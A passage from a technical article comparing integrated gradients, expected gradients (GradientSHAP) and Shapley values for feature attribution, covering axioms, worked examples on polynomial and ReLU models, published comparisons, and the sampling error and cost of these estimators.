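| All single-baseline methods, for smooth models | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All single-baseline methods, for smooth models | A rule for products of powers, and continuity when polynomials approximate the model |

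Affine scale invariance means that converting the model, input and baseline together from one unit to another, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the attributions. A path method that satisfies this axiom must use the same shape of path for every input and baseline, which rules out the curves that Lerma and Lucas found.

Proportionality requires the attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the input $(5, 1)$, integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. The axiom suits investors who put money into a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that it looks less natural for machine-learning models. Sundararajan and Najmi had used it in an earlier uniqueness claim, but their proof also relied on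 cost-sharing results that assume non-negative shares.

Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the output is everywhere at least as steep in one feature as in another, the first gets at least as much attribution per unit of change. The rule for products of powers divides attribution in proportion to the exponents. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ with a baseline of zeros, feature 1 gets 100/101 of the output and feature 2 gets 1/101, whereas the Shapley value gives each half.

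Anyone who accepts one of these sets of axioms has to use integrated gradients for a single baseline, but accepting it is a judgement about what credit should mean. Sarpong and Commey treat choosing a method as choosing which axioms to keep, since impossibility theorems rule out having every desirable property at once.

### What follows for averages over baselines

The uniqueness theorems cover methods with one fixed baseline. They don't apply directly to expected gradients, which averages over lines that start from different baselines. The five axioms Erion and colleagues list don't determine expected gradients uniquely, because random-baseline Shapley values also satisfy all five, with the same condition for symmetry, but split the total differently in the worked example.

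Uniqueness does follow if we also assume that the attribution for a distribution is the average of the attributions for its individual baselines. Any row of the table then leaves integrated gradients as the only method for each baseline, and averaging gives expected gradients. But the five axioms don't imply this assumption. A method that used expected gradients for up to ten baselines and Shapley values for more than ten would satisfy all five axioms but violate the assumption.

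An axiom that holds for every baseline can also fail for the attributions averaged over baselines. In the example with $(x_1 + x_2)^2$, the output depends only on the sum, and each feature is 1 above its baseline mean. Proportionality applied to changes from the mean would make the attributions equal, but they are 1 and 2.

Non-decreasing positivity carries over if the output never decreases along any monotone path from any baseline to the input. Suppose a model's predicted price for a house strictly increases with every feature. The axiom then rules out negative attributions only for a house that equals or exceeds every baseline house in size and every other feature, which few houses in a dataset would do.

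## When GradientSHAP equals a Shapley value and when it does not

Expected gradients and the random-baseline Shapley value both divide $f(x) - f(b)$ among the features for each baseline $b$, then average the results over the baselines. If the two methods divide it the same way for every baseline, their averages are also equal, so most of the comparison can be made with a single baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi call the single-baseline Shapley value Baseline Shapley.

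### Edges and diagonals

With two features, $b$ and $x$ are opposite corners of a rectangle. The other two corners take one feature from $x$ and the other from $b$. With $d$ features, the rectangle becomes a box with $2^d$ corners, one for each subset of features taken from $x$.

An order of arrival is a route from $b$ to $x$ along the edges of this box, because each arrival switches one feature from its baseline value to its input value. The Shapley value averages over all such routes. For two features, the value for feature 1 is the average change in output along the two edges on which $x_1$ changes:

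$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x_1, b_2) - f(b_1, b_2)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x_1, x_2) - f(b_1, x_2)\bigr].$$

Integrated gradients instead moves all the features together along the diagonal of the box, so it depends only on the model's gradients along that line. The Shapley value uses only the model's outputs at the corners.

Two models can therefore have the same Shapley values but different integrated gradients, even if they agree on every input that could occur. If both features are always 0 or 1, the models $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1 x_2^2$ have identical outputs. For the input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$, the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2 for both models. Integrated gradients also gives 1/2 and 1/2 for the first model, but 1/3 and 2/3 for the second. The difference comes entirely from inputs such as $(0.5, 0.5)$, which never occur in the data.

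### Models on which they agree

For a linear model with coefficients $a_i$, switching feature $i$ from its baseline value $b_i$ to its input value $x_i$ changes the output by $a_i(x_i - b_i)$, whichever features have already been switched. The partial derivative is $a_i$ everywhere, so integrated gradients gives the same number. This agreement is weak evidence for either method. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) shows that several other methods also give exact Shapley values for linear models when the baseline is zero. One of them is gradient times input, which fails on the saturated function.

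The two methods also agree on additive models, which have the form $f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$. Each $f_i$ can be any differentiable function of its one feature. Feature $i$ adds $f_i(x_i) - f_i(b_i)$ in every order of arrival. On the diagonal, its partial derivative depends only on its own value, so the integral gives $f_i(x_i) - f_i(b_i)$ as well. Averaging over baselines gives

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}_b\bigl[f_i(b_i)\bigr],$$

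which Laberge and colleagues derive for both methods with a whole dataset as the baselines. The functions can't have jumps, though. The model that adds 20,000 to the price of houses above 100 square metres is additive, and for a baseline house below the threshold and an input house above it, the Shapley value for floor area is 20,000. Integrated gradients gives 0.

GradientSHAP also agrees with the Shapley value for some models with interactions. The two agree whenever the model is linear in each feature separately, so that the output is a straight-line function of any one feature when the others are fixed. The product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ meets this condition, but $x_1 x_2^2$ doesn't because it isn't linear in $x_2$. The proof uses a formula for the Shapley value that Guillermo Owen published in 1972.

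Suppose each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, so what feature $i$ adds on average is its Shapley value. If it arrives at time $\alpha$, each other feature is already there with probability $\alpha$. The probability that exactly the group $S$ is there is therefore $\alpha^{|S|}(1 - \alpha)^{d - 1 - |S|}$, and averaging over arrival times gives

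$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \alpha^{|S|}(1 - \alpha)^{d - 1 - |S|}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]\, d\alpha.$$

This equals the usual Shapley formula because $\int_0^1 \alpha^{|S|}(1 - \alpha)^{d - 1 - |S|}\, d\alpha = |S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!/d!$.

GradientSHAP takes the gradient at position $\alpha$ on the diagonal, where feature $j$ has the value $b_j + \alpha(x_j - b_j)$. This is the average value of a feature that equals $x_j$ with probability $\alpha$ and $b_j$ otherwise. If the model is linear in each feature separately, its partial derivative with respect to feature $i$ is linear in each of the other features. The derivative at a feature's average value then equals the average of the derivatives at $x_j$ and $b_j$, with the same probabilities, and we can apply this to one feature at a time. The partial derivative on the diagonal is therefore the average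 of its values over the groups $S$, with the probabilities in Owen's formula. Because the model is also linear in feature $i$, multiplying the derivative for a group $S$ by $x_i - b_i$ gives $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. The two integrands are therefore equal at every $\alpha$, and so are the attributions.

For instance, the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ produced the game in the first table, where the Shapley values were 2 and 3. Its partial derivatives on the diagonal are $1 + 2\alpha$ and $2 + 2\alpha$, which also integrate to 2 and 3.

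In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) use the same integral to prove agreement for a product of distinct features. By linearity, agreement extends to any sum of one-feature functions and such products. This includes every quadratic model, since each term either involves one feature or is a product of two different features. The attributions of 1 and 2 that expected gradients gave for $(x_1 + x_2)^2$ in the previous section are therefore also the random-baseline Shapley values.

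### Aumann-Shapley values and cost sharing

Integrated gradients is also a Shapley value, but for a game with infinitely many players. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed the theory of such games in a 1974 book, and economists have used it to divide shared costs.

Suppose two departments use $q_1$ and $q_2$ litres of water, and the firm pays $C(q_1, q_2)$ in total. One way to divide the bill is to make each department a player and compute the ordinary Shapley value. Another is to make every litre a player. When a litre arrives in a random order, some fraction $\alpha$ of all the litres is already there. Because there are so many, this includes almost exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of each department's litres. One more litre for department $i$ then costs about $\partial C/\partial q_i$ at the point $(\alpha q_1, \alpha q_2)$. Adding up the costs of all its litres gives the department's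 bill,

$$q_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(\alpha q_1, \alpha q_2)\, d\alpha.$$

This is the Aumann-Shapley value. It is the same as integrated gradients for the function $C$ with a baseline of zero.

Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two attribution methods with a similar argument. They split the change in each feature into $m$ equal steps and treat each step as a player. As $m$ grows, the grid becomes finer and the routes from $b$ to $x$ concentrate near the diagonal.

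The model $x_1 x_2^2$ shows how quickly this happens. Going from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the output rises by 1. A step of feature 1 finds that feature 2 has already taken $k$ of its steps, with every $k$ from 0 to $m$ equally likely, and it adds $k^2/m^3$. Summing the expected contributions of the $m$ steps gives feature 1 a total of

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{6m}.$$

This is 1/2, the ordinary Shapley value, when $m = 1$. It falls to about 0.42 for $m = 2$ and 0.35 for $m = 10$, and approaches 1/3, the integrated gradients attribution, as $m$ grows.

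Ancona and colleagues question whether this picture suits machine learning, where a model may have a limited number of features that each matter a lot. A patient's age is one number, and nothing in the data corresponds to adding a small piece of it. Images have thousands of features, but that alone doesn't make the two methods agree. Halfway through an order of arrival, a photograph with a black baseline has half its pixels in place and half black, while halfway along the diagonal every pixel is at half its brightness. A network that responds to contrasts between neighbouring pixels may give very different outputs for these two images.

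### Splitting an interaction

Suppose a model is a product of powers, $f(x) = x_1^{k_1} \cdots x_d^{k_d}$ with every $k_i$ at least 1, and the baseline is zero. Let $K$ be the sum of the exponents. At position $\alpha$, the partial derivative for feature $i$ times its change is $k_i \alpha^{K-1} f(x)$, and integrating this gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, 0) = \frac{k_i}{K}\, f(x).$$

The exponents don't affect how the Shapley value divides the output among the features. The output stays at 0 until the last feature is added, so that feature is credited with all of $f(x)$. Each feature is last in the same number of orders, so every share is $f(x)/d$.

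*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) generalises both rules to models that a Taylor series can represent. In such a series, the change in output is a sum of terms, each a constant times a product of powers of the changes $\delta_i = x_i - b_i$. Both methods attribute a term with only one feature entirely to that feature. Integrated gradients divides a term with several features in proportion to their exponents, whereas the Shapley value divides it equally among them.

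One of Deng and colleagues' examples is the polynomial

$$x_1 + x_2^2 + x_3^3 + x_1 x_2 + x_1^2 x_2 + x_1 x_2 x_3^2.$$

At the input $(1, 1, 1)$ with a baseline of zeros, each term equals 1, and the two methods divide them as follows.

| Term | Integrated gradients ($x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$) | Shapley value ($x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| $x_2^2$ | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
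| $x_3^3$ | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| $x_1^2 x_2$ | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| $x_1 x_2 x_3^2$ | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Total | 2.42, 2.08, 1.5 | 2.33, 2.33, 1.33 |

Only the last two terms make the attributions differ, but that changes the ranking. Features 1 and 2 tie under the Shapley value, while integrated gradients ranks feature 1 higher.

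The two methods can differ only on terms that contain at least two features with unequal exponents. The simplest such term is $\delta_1^2 \delta_2$, so the disagreement starts at the third order. Moving the baseline halfway towards the input shrinks third-order terms to an eighth of their size but only halves first-order terms. So for a smooth model, the two methods usually agree closely when the baseline is close to the input.

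The running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$, has exactly one term of this kind. Feng and colleagues give formulas for both attributions of this model with any baseline. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\phi_1 - \mathrm{IG}_1 = \frac{(x_1 - b_1)(x_2 - b_2)^2}{6}.$$

For the input $(2, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, this is $2 \times 1/6 = 1/3$. The Shapley values are 1 and 1, while integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 4/3. With the baseline $(1, 1)$, only feature 1 changes, so both methods give 1 and 0. Averaging over the two baselines gives Shapley values of 1 and 1/2, and expected gradients attributions of 5/6 and 2/3.

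Averaging over baselines can also cancel the difference between the two methods. If the baselines are $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$ instead, the differences for feature 1 are $1/3$ and $-1/3$, which average to zero. Expected gradients then equals the random-baseline Shapley value, even though the two methods disagree for each baseline.

Taylor series don't apply directly to networks built from ReLU units, because the function $\max(0, z)$ has a kink. But one such unit is enough for the methods to disagree. Take

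$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\, 2x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$. On the diagonal, the expression inside is $3\alpha - 1$, so the unit is off for the first third of the way and on for the rest. While it is on, the partial derivatives are 2 and 1, and integrated gradients gives $2 \times 2/3 = 4/3$ and $1 \times 2/3 = 2/3$. At the corners, the outputs are 0 for no features, 1 for feature 1 alone, 0 for feature 2 alone, and 2 for both. The Shapley values are therefore $(1 + 2)/2 = 3/2$ and $(0 + 1)/2 = 1/2$.

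Changing the constant from 1 to another threshold $c$ shows where the difference comes from.

| Threshold $c$ | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| 1 | 4/3, 2/3 | 3/2, 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Integrated gradients keeps the ratio of 2 to 1 throughout because both derivatives become non-zero at the same moment. The Shapley value also depends on what each feature can do alone. With a threshold of 1, feature 1 can turn the unit on by itself and feature 2 can't, so feature 1 gets three times as much as feature 2. With a threshold of 2, neither can turn it on alone, and they get equal shares.

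### What independence and linearity contribute

According to SHAP's project page, expected gradients compute approximate SHAP values if the features are independent and the model is approximately linear between each baseline and the input.

Lundberg and Lee used the conditional Shapley value to define SHAP values. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that it equals the random-baseline Shapley value when the features are independent, because the present features then carry no information about the absent ones. If the model is linear, the random-baseline Shapley value equals expected gradients.

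Three small models illustrate the difference between GradientSHAP and Shapley values. Each model has two features, each feature is 0 or 1 equally often, the baselines are drawn from the data distribution, and the input is $(1, 1)$.

| Model | Features | Conditional Shapley | Random-baseline Shapley | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Copies of each other | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
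| $x_1 x_2^2$ | Independent | 3/8, 3/8 | 3/8, 3/8 | 1/3, 5/12 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | Independent | 3/8, 3/8 | 3/8, 3/8 | 3/8, 3/8 |

The first row is the example from Janzing and colleagues. The model is linear, so expected gradients matches the random-baseline value, but the features are dependent, so the conditional value differs. In the second row, the features are independent, so the two Shapley values are equal, but expected gradients differs from both. In the third row, all three methods agree because the model, though not linear overall, is linear in each feature separately.

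If the model is linear or belongs to one of the other classes above, expected gradients equals the random-baseline Shapley value for a given set of baselines, even when features are correlated. Someone who wants interventional values, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, therefore doesn't need independent features for these models.

Shuffling each column of the baseline dataset separately makes the features independent, but it also changes the quantity being explained. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of the model $x_1 x_2$ with baselines $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The mean baseline output is 1/2. Shuffling produces all four combinations of 0 and 1 equally often, which lowers the mean to 1/4. The attributions for the input $(1, 1)$ must then add up to 3/4 instead of 1/2.

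The conditional value may not be a good target anyway. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input whose value for each feature occurs nowhere else in the dataset, which is common with continuous measurements. Conditioning on any one feature then leaves only that input. Whichever feature is added first gets the whole difference from the mean output, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model. Grouping similar values avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values have to be. In their diabetes data, two reasonable settings gave noticeably different results.

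The linearity assumption needs care because "between" could mean the line from baseline to input or the whole box. Linearity on the line isn't enough. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + (x_1 - x_2)^3$$

with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$. On the diagonal, the cubed part is 0, the output rises in a straight line, and the gradient is $(1, 0)$ throughout. Integrated gradients gives 1 and 0. But the output is 2 with only feature 1 present and $-1$ with only feature 2 present, so the Shapley values are 2 and $-1$. Even a perfectly constant gradient on the line doesn't show that the result is a Shapley value, since the gradients never reach the corners.

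If the model is linear on the whole box, the two methods agree. This assumption allows a different linear function for each baseline, but if two baselines are both below the input in every feature, their boxes overlap, so the model must have the same coefficients on both.

Captum's version of the second assumption is that "the explanation model is linear". In Lundberg and Lee's terms, the explanation model is the sum $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, which is linear for every method that adds up feature attributions. Guaranteeing a match with Shapley values requires an assumption about the network itself, which this one does not restrict.

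The SHAP documentation presents drawing baselines from a dataset as the way to make integrated gradients approximate SHAP values. This removes one difference, because both methods then compare the input with the same baselines. But GradientSHAP still follows the diagonal from each baseline to the input, while Shapley values average over paths along the edges. In the running example, more draws therefore bring the GradientSHAP estimate for feature 1 closer to 5/6, not to the Shapley value of 1.

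### Which division is better

Sundararajan and Najmi compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, using a baseline of zeros and the input $(5, 1)$. Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to feature 2, which makes sense if one regards the smaller value as the critical one. They report Shapley values of 2.5 and $-1.5$, but this appears to be an error. By their definition each feature gets 1/2, because the minimum is 0 until both features are present.

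The same function shows a weakness of integrated gradients, which can lower a feature's attribution when its value rises, even though the model's output never falls when a feature rises. If $x_2$ stays at 1 and $x_1$ rises from 0.9 to 1.1, feature 1's attribution drops from 0.9 to 0, because integrated gradients gives all the credit to the feature with the smaller value. The Shapley value for feature 1 rises from 0.45 to 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi call the property that integrated gradients lacks demand monotonicity, and it is one of the axioms they use to single out the Shapley value.

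The example also shows that two nearly identical inputs can have very different integrated gradients. Ancona and colleagues list five axioms that they say only the Shapley value satisfies, including continuity, which rules out such jumps. That claim is too strong for smooth models, where integrated gradients also changes continuously and satisfies the other four axioms. The jump occurs only if the model has a kink and a small change in the input moves the line between baseline and input from one side of the kink to the other. Expected gradients with a continuous baseline distribution replaces the jump with a gradual change, because the lines from different baselines switch sides at different inputs.

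Proportionality is part of the case for integrated gradients. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the input $(5, 1)$, Sundararajan and Najmi find its 5-to-1 split "a bit more principled" than the Shapley values of 170 and 46. The difference comes from the mixed terms, $3x_1^2x_2 = 75$ and $3x_1x_2^2 = 15$. Integrated gradients splits each term in proportion to its exponents, so feature 1 gets two thirds of the first and one third of the second, while the Shapley value halves both. Sundararajan and Najmi also favour the inputs that integrated gradients uses for images. With a black baseline, these are darker versions of the photograph, whereas the Shapley value needs mixtures of original and black pixels.

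Changing how the data record a quantity can change the attributions from integrated gradients but not the Shapley values. Suppose a model computes the soil needed for a square garden bed as depth times side squared. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients attributes 1/3 of the output to depth. If the dataset recorded the area instead of the side, the model would be depth times area, and depth would get 1/2. The Shapley value gives depth 1/2 in both cases because it uses only the baseline and final values of each feature.

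If the dataset instead records the bed's length and width in separate columns, the model is a product of three features, and both methods give each feature 1/3. Depth's share under integrated gradients is the same as when the dataset recorded the side, but its Shapley value falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because length and width count as two players, whereas the side counted as one. In general, if we replace a feature with several copies and the model averages them, the integrated gradients of the copies add up to that of the original feature, but their Shapley values may not add up to the original's.

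Which of these matters more depends on the data. The Shapley value seems preferable for tables with a few meaningful columns, because a table may hold income or its logarithm, and an explanation that changes with this choice is hard to defend. Integrated gradients are better suited to images, because the number of pixels often reflects the camera or a resizing step, and a region's total attribution shouldn't depend on that number.

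### Measured differences on trained networks

Ancona and colleagues compared integrated gradients with Shapley values on three trained networks. The first predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, few enough to compute exact Shapley values with $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ evaluations for each of 100 test examples. The second looked for short patterns in DNA sequences 200 letters long, and the third classified 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. For these two, they sampled orders of arrival until the estimates settled, which took about 6 million evaluations for the digits. They measured the average error of the attributions and how well the feature rankings agreed.

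They concluded that the methods that work backwards through a network, including integrated gradients, are fast but coarse approximations of Shapley values. Their own method, which approximates Shapley values by passing probability distributions through the network, was clearly closer on all three tasks. Unlike integrated gradients, it was designed for this purpose, so the comparison is better evidence of which method to use as an approximation than of how misleading integrated gradients would be in practice.

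Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo reached a milder conclusion with simulated tabular data. They trained a ReLU network on 10,000 noisy examples generated from a formula with five features and no interactions. Both methods agree exactly on the formula, so any disagreement on the network comes from interactions that the network introduced in training. They found disagreement for all five features over 100 test inputs, but judged it small.

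Their second formula had eight features and several interactions, including $0.5x_3x_4^2$ and $2\max(x_5, x_6)$. The two methods give different results for this formula even without a network, and training a network on it didn't make the differences much larger. Feng and colleagues describe the differences as "not excessively big" and suggest choosing whichever method is more convenient. They prefer the Shapley value because it also works for decision trees.

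The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Feng and colleagues used simple formulas with few features and judged the size of the differences directly, while Ancona and colleagues included image and DNA networks and compared integrated gradients with methods built to approximate Shapley values. Both used a single baseline for each task, so neither measured how far expected gradients with a whole dataset of baselines is from the random-baseline Shapley value. That distance could be smaller, because differences from separate baselines can cancel, but the running example shows that they don't always do so. With up to about 20 features, a user can check by computing the exact Shapley values for the same baselines.

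## Sampling error and the number of draws

The four draws in the worked example ranked feature 2 above feature 1, but expected gradients ranks feature 1 higher. More draws reduce this kind of error, but they don't reduce some other kinds.

### What more draws can and cannot fix

GradientSHAP is unbiased even with one draw, meaning that its estimates, averaged over all possible runs, equal expected gradients. A training procedure can therefore use one draw per example and let the errors average out. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Shapley Values* that another Shapley estimator, sampled Kernel SHAP, can't be called unbiased, because there is always some chance that the sampled groups leave the regression without a unique solution, though the bias was negligible in their four-player example.

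Taking absolute values makes unbiased estimates biased. If a feature's true attribution is 0, the estimates scatter around 0, but their absolute values average about 0.8 standard errors if the estimates are roughly normal. People often rank features over a whole dataset by their average absolute attribution. With few draws, this ranking favours features with noisy gradients.

GradientSHAP is also unbiased only for expected gradients. In the running example, feature 1 has an expected gradients value of 5/6 and a random-baseline Shapley value of 1. The expected squared distance between the estimate for feature 1 and its Shapley value is

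$$\frac{1}{36} + \frac{0.206}{n}$$

after $n$ draws. The first term is the systematic difference between the two methods, and from the eighth draw onwards it is the larger one. After 200 draws the estimate typically lies within about 0.03 of 5/6. Someone who took that as the uncertainty about the Shapley value would almost certainly rule out the correct answer, 1.

### The standard error

The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated runs. If $G_i$ is the contribution of one draw to feature $i$, then $n$ independent draws give

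$$\mathrm{SE}_i = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G_i)}{n}}.$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many draws. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, though gradients may vary more in a model with many features.

Each draw picks a baseline and a position, and the variance splits accordingly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G_i) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_b\bigl(\mathrm{IG}_i(x, b)\bigr)}_{\text{choice of baseline}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_\alpha(G_i \mid b)\bigr]}_{\text{position on the line}}.$$

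The baseline part measures how much integrated gradients differs from one baseline to another. The position part measures how much the gradient varies along a line, averaged over the lines.

For feature 2 in the running example, a draw with baseline $(0, 0)$ contributes $4\alpha^2$ and a draw with baseline $(1, 1)$ contributes 0. Integrated gradients gives 4/3 and 0 for the two baselines. Both values are 2/3 away from their mean, so the baseline part of the variance is $(2/3)^2 = 0.444$. On the line from $(0, 0)$, the variance of $4\alpha^2$ is $16/5 - 16/9 = 1.422$. On the line from $(1, 1)$ the variance is 0, so the position part is the average of the two, 0.711.

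| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 1 minus feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Variance from the baseline | 0.028 | 0.444 | 0.694 |
| Variance from the position | 0.178 | 0.711 | 0.178 |
| Variance of one draw | 0.206 | 1.156 | 0.872 |
| Standard error, 5 draws | 0.203 | 0.481 | 0.418 |
| Standard error, 200 draws | 0.032 | 0.076 | 0.066 |

The last column has to be calculated from the difference between the two features within each draw. Both features share the same draws, so their errors are correlated, and combining their standard errors as if they were independent would give the wrong answer.

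Feature 1's true lead over feature 2 is 1/6, much less than the lead's standard error of 0.418 at 5 draws. Working through the possible combinations of baselines and positions shows that 5 draws put feature 2 ahead in 34 percent of runs. With 200 draws, this happens in fewer than 1 percent. Precise values require far more draws than a correct ranking. Reducing feature 2's standard error to 0.01 takes about 11,600 draws in this two-feature model.

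### The completeness gap

Completeness requires the attributions to sum to $f(x)$ minus the mean baseline output, and the completeness gap is the amount by which the estimated attributions miss this total. The attributions from the four draws sum to 2.09 instead of 1.5, so the gap is 0.59. Checking the gap requires the mean baseline output, which takes one forward pass per baseline to compute and can be reused for every input the user explains.

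The contributions from a single draw need not sum to the change in output, because they sum to the slope at one point on the line. On the line from $(0, 0)$ in the running example, that sum can be anything from 0 to 6, although the output rises by 2. The gap is sampling error, so averaging over more draws shrinks it. After 200 draws, its standard deviation is about 0.1.

A large gap means that at least some of the attributions are wrong, because the gap is the sum of their errors. A small gap is weaker evidence that the attributions are right, since errors of opposite sign cancel. Consider $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. The true attributions are 1 and $-1$. A single draw at position $\alpha$ gives $2\alpha$ and $-2\alpha$, which sum to the correct total of 0, so the gap is zero even though feature 1's attribution could be anything between 0 and 2.

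The gap does reveal one failure that the standard error misses. Suppose the output rises by 1 over a thousandth of the line's length and is flat elsewhere. In 82 percent of runs, all 200 draws miss the steep part. Every attribution and every standard error calculated from the draws is then 0, but the gap is $-1$. If a gap stays the same as the number of draws grows, the likely cause is a jump in the model, as in the house-price example.

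Whether checking the sum of the attributions reveals sampling error can depend on which mean output the user subtracts from the model's output. Suppose every draw in the running example picked the baseline $(1, 1)$. The attributions would be 1 and 0, and their sum would match exactly if the user subtracted the mean output of the drawn baselines. Subtracting the mean output over the whole baseline dataset would instead show a gap of $-0.5$.

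Permutation sampling averages each input's contribution over random orders of adding the inputs. Mei and Lin note that the contributions along each order add up exactly to the total, so the average does too, however few orders one samples. Kernel SHAP imposes the total as a constraint. Completeness therefore cannot be used to check either method's sampling error.

### Getting more from the same number of gradients

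One might expect it to help to take several positions on each line before moving to the next baseline. With $m$ random baselines and $k$ random positions on each line, the variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_b(\mathrm{IG}_i)}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}_b[\mathrm{Var}_\alpha(G_i \mid b)]}{mk}.$$

If the total number of gradients $mk$ is fixed, the second term stays the same while the first grows with $k$. Drawing a new baseline for every gradient is therefore best when the baselines and positions are both random. Using several positions per line makes sense only if baselines are scarce or the user spaces the positions evenly.

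Stratified sampling spreads the positions by cutting the line into equal segments and drawing one position from each. Low-discrepancy sequences place each new position in a large gap between earlier ones, which also spreads them but doesn't require the user to fix the number of positions in advance. The user can also balance the baselines by using every row of the dataset equally often. The table compares these options for feature 2 in the running example.

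| Use of 200 gradients | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 200 random baselines, one random position each | 0.076 |
| 20 random baselines, 10 random positions each | 0.161 |
| 20 random baselines, one position in each tenth of the line | 0.149 |
| 200 random baselines, one position in each 200th of the range | 0.063 |
| Each baseline 100 times, random positions | 0.060 |
| Each baseline 100 times, one position in each hundredth of the line | 0.0007 |

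Spreading the positions evenly or using the baselines equally often reduces the error by about a fifth when done alone. Doing both nearly eliminates the error, because the only variation left is the small amount within each segment. This example is unusually favourable because it has only two baselines and a smooth model.

Using each row of a dataset once as the baseline removes the sampling error that comes from drawing baselines, but this takes as many draws as there are rows. Drawing 200 of 50,000 rows without repeats barely differs from drawing them independently. A user can first shrink the dataset to, say, 200 rows, but then the average of the draws converges to expected gradients for those 200 rows. If they are a random sample of the full dataset, the choice of rows still introduces baseline error.

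Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, study a case in which the baseline part of the error disappears. Their baselines all lie on one line between a fixed reference and the input, so the average over baselines and positions reduces to a single weighted integral. For smooth models, $m$ evenly spaced points give an error of order $1/m$, against $1/\sqrt{m}$ for random sampling. On a function of three variables, even spacing reduced the error by orders of magnitude for the same number of gradients. The midpoint rule, which evaluates the gradient at the middle of each segment, can reduce it further. The error bound in *GRALIS* (2026), for a related method that combines gradients with groups of features, has a midpoint term of order $1/k^2$ for $k$ points. Random sampling adds a term of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, which more points on the line don't reduce. GradientSHAP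 with a dataset of baselines has the same limitation.

Choosing better baselines has reduced the error of expected gradients on trained networks. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, select baselines with kernel thinning, an algorithm that looks for a small subset whose averages of smooth functions stay close to those of the full dataset. They measured error against attributions computed from a much larger set of baselines, and repeated the experiment 33 times. Compared with a random subset of the same size, kernel thinning lowered the mean error by 35 percent on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 40 percent on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and 21 percent on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Random sampling needed two to three times as many baselines to reach the same error.

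The selection takes seconds and doesn't involve the model, so one subset can be used for many explanations. But it can reduce only the variance that comes from the baselines. For feature 1 in the running example, 86 percent of the variance comes from the position, so better baselines would hardly help.

### Cost compared with other methods

The variance formula also shows when GradientSHAP is better than computing integrated gradients for each of several random baselines. Even when $k$ evenly spaced points give each integral exactly, GradientSHAP has the smaller variance for the same total number of gradients if the position part is less than $k - 1$ times the baseline part. In the running example, this holds for feature 2 when $k \geq 3$ and for feature 1 when $k \geq 8$. Integrated gradients usually needs at least 20 points, so GradientSHAP will often be the better choice for a large dataset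 of baselines. With only a few baselines, running integrated gradients on all of them is better.

Estimators of Shapley values aim at a different quantity, so their errors aren't directly comparable. The costs are:

| Method | Target | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP, $n$ draws | Expected gradients | $n$ gradients |
| Integrated gradients, $m$ baselines, $k$ points | Expected gradients | $mk$ gradients |
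| Permutation sampling, $B$ orders, $d$ features | Shapley value | About $B(d - 1)$ evaluations |
| Kernel SHAP, $M$ groups | Shapley value | $M$ evaluations |

An evaluation here means computing the worth of one group of features. This takes one model run with a single baseline, or 100 runs when averaging over 100 baselines.

Shapley estimators have improved considerably, and much of the gain comes from pairing, which means evaluating each sampled group of features together with the group of all the other features. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired sampling gives exact Shapley values if the game has no interactions among three or more players. In that case, permutation sampling needs only one order and its reverse.

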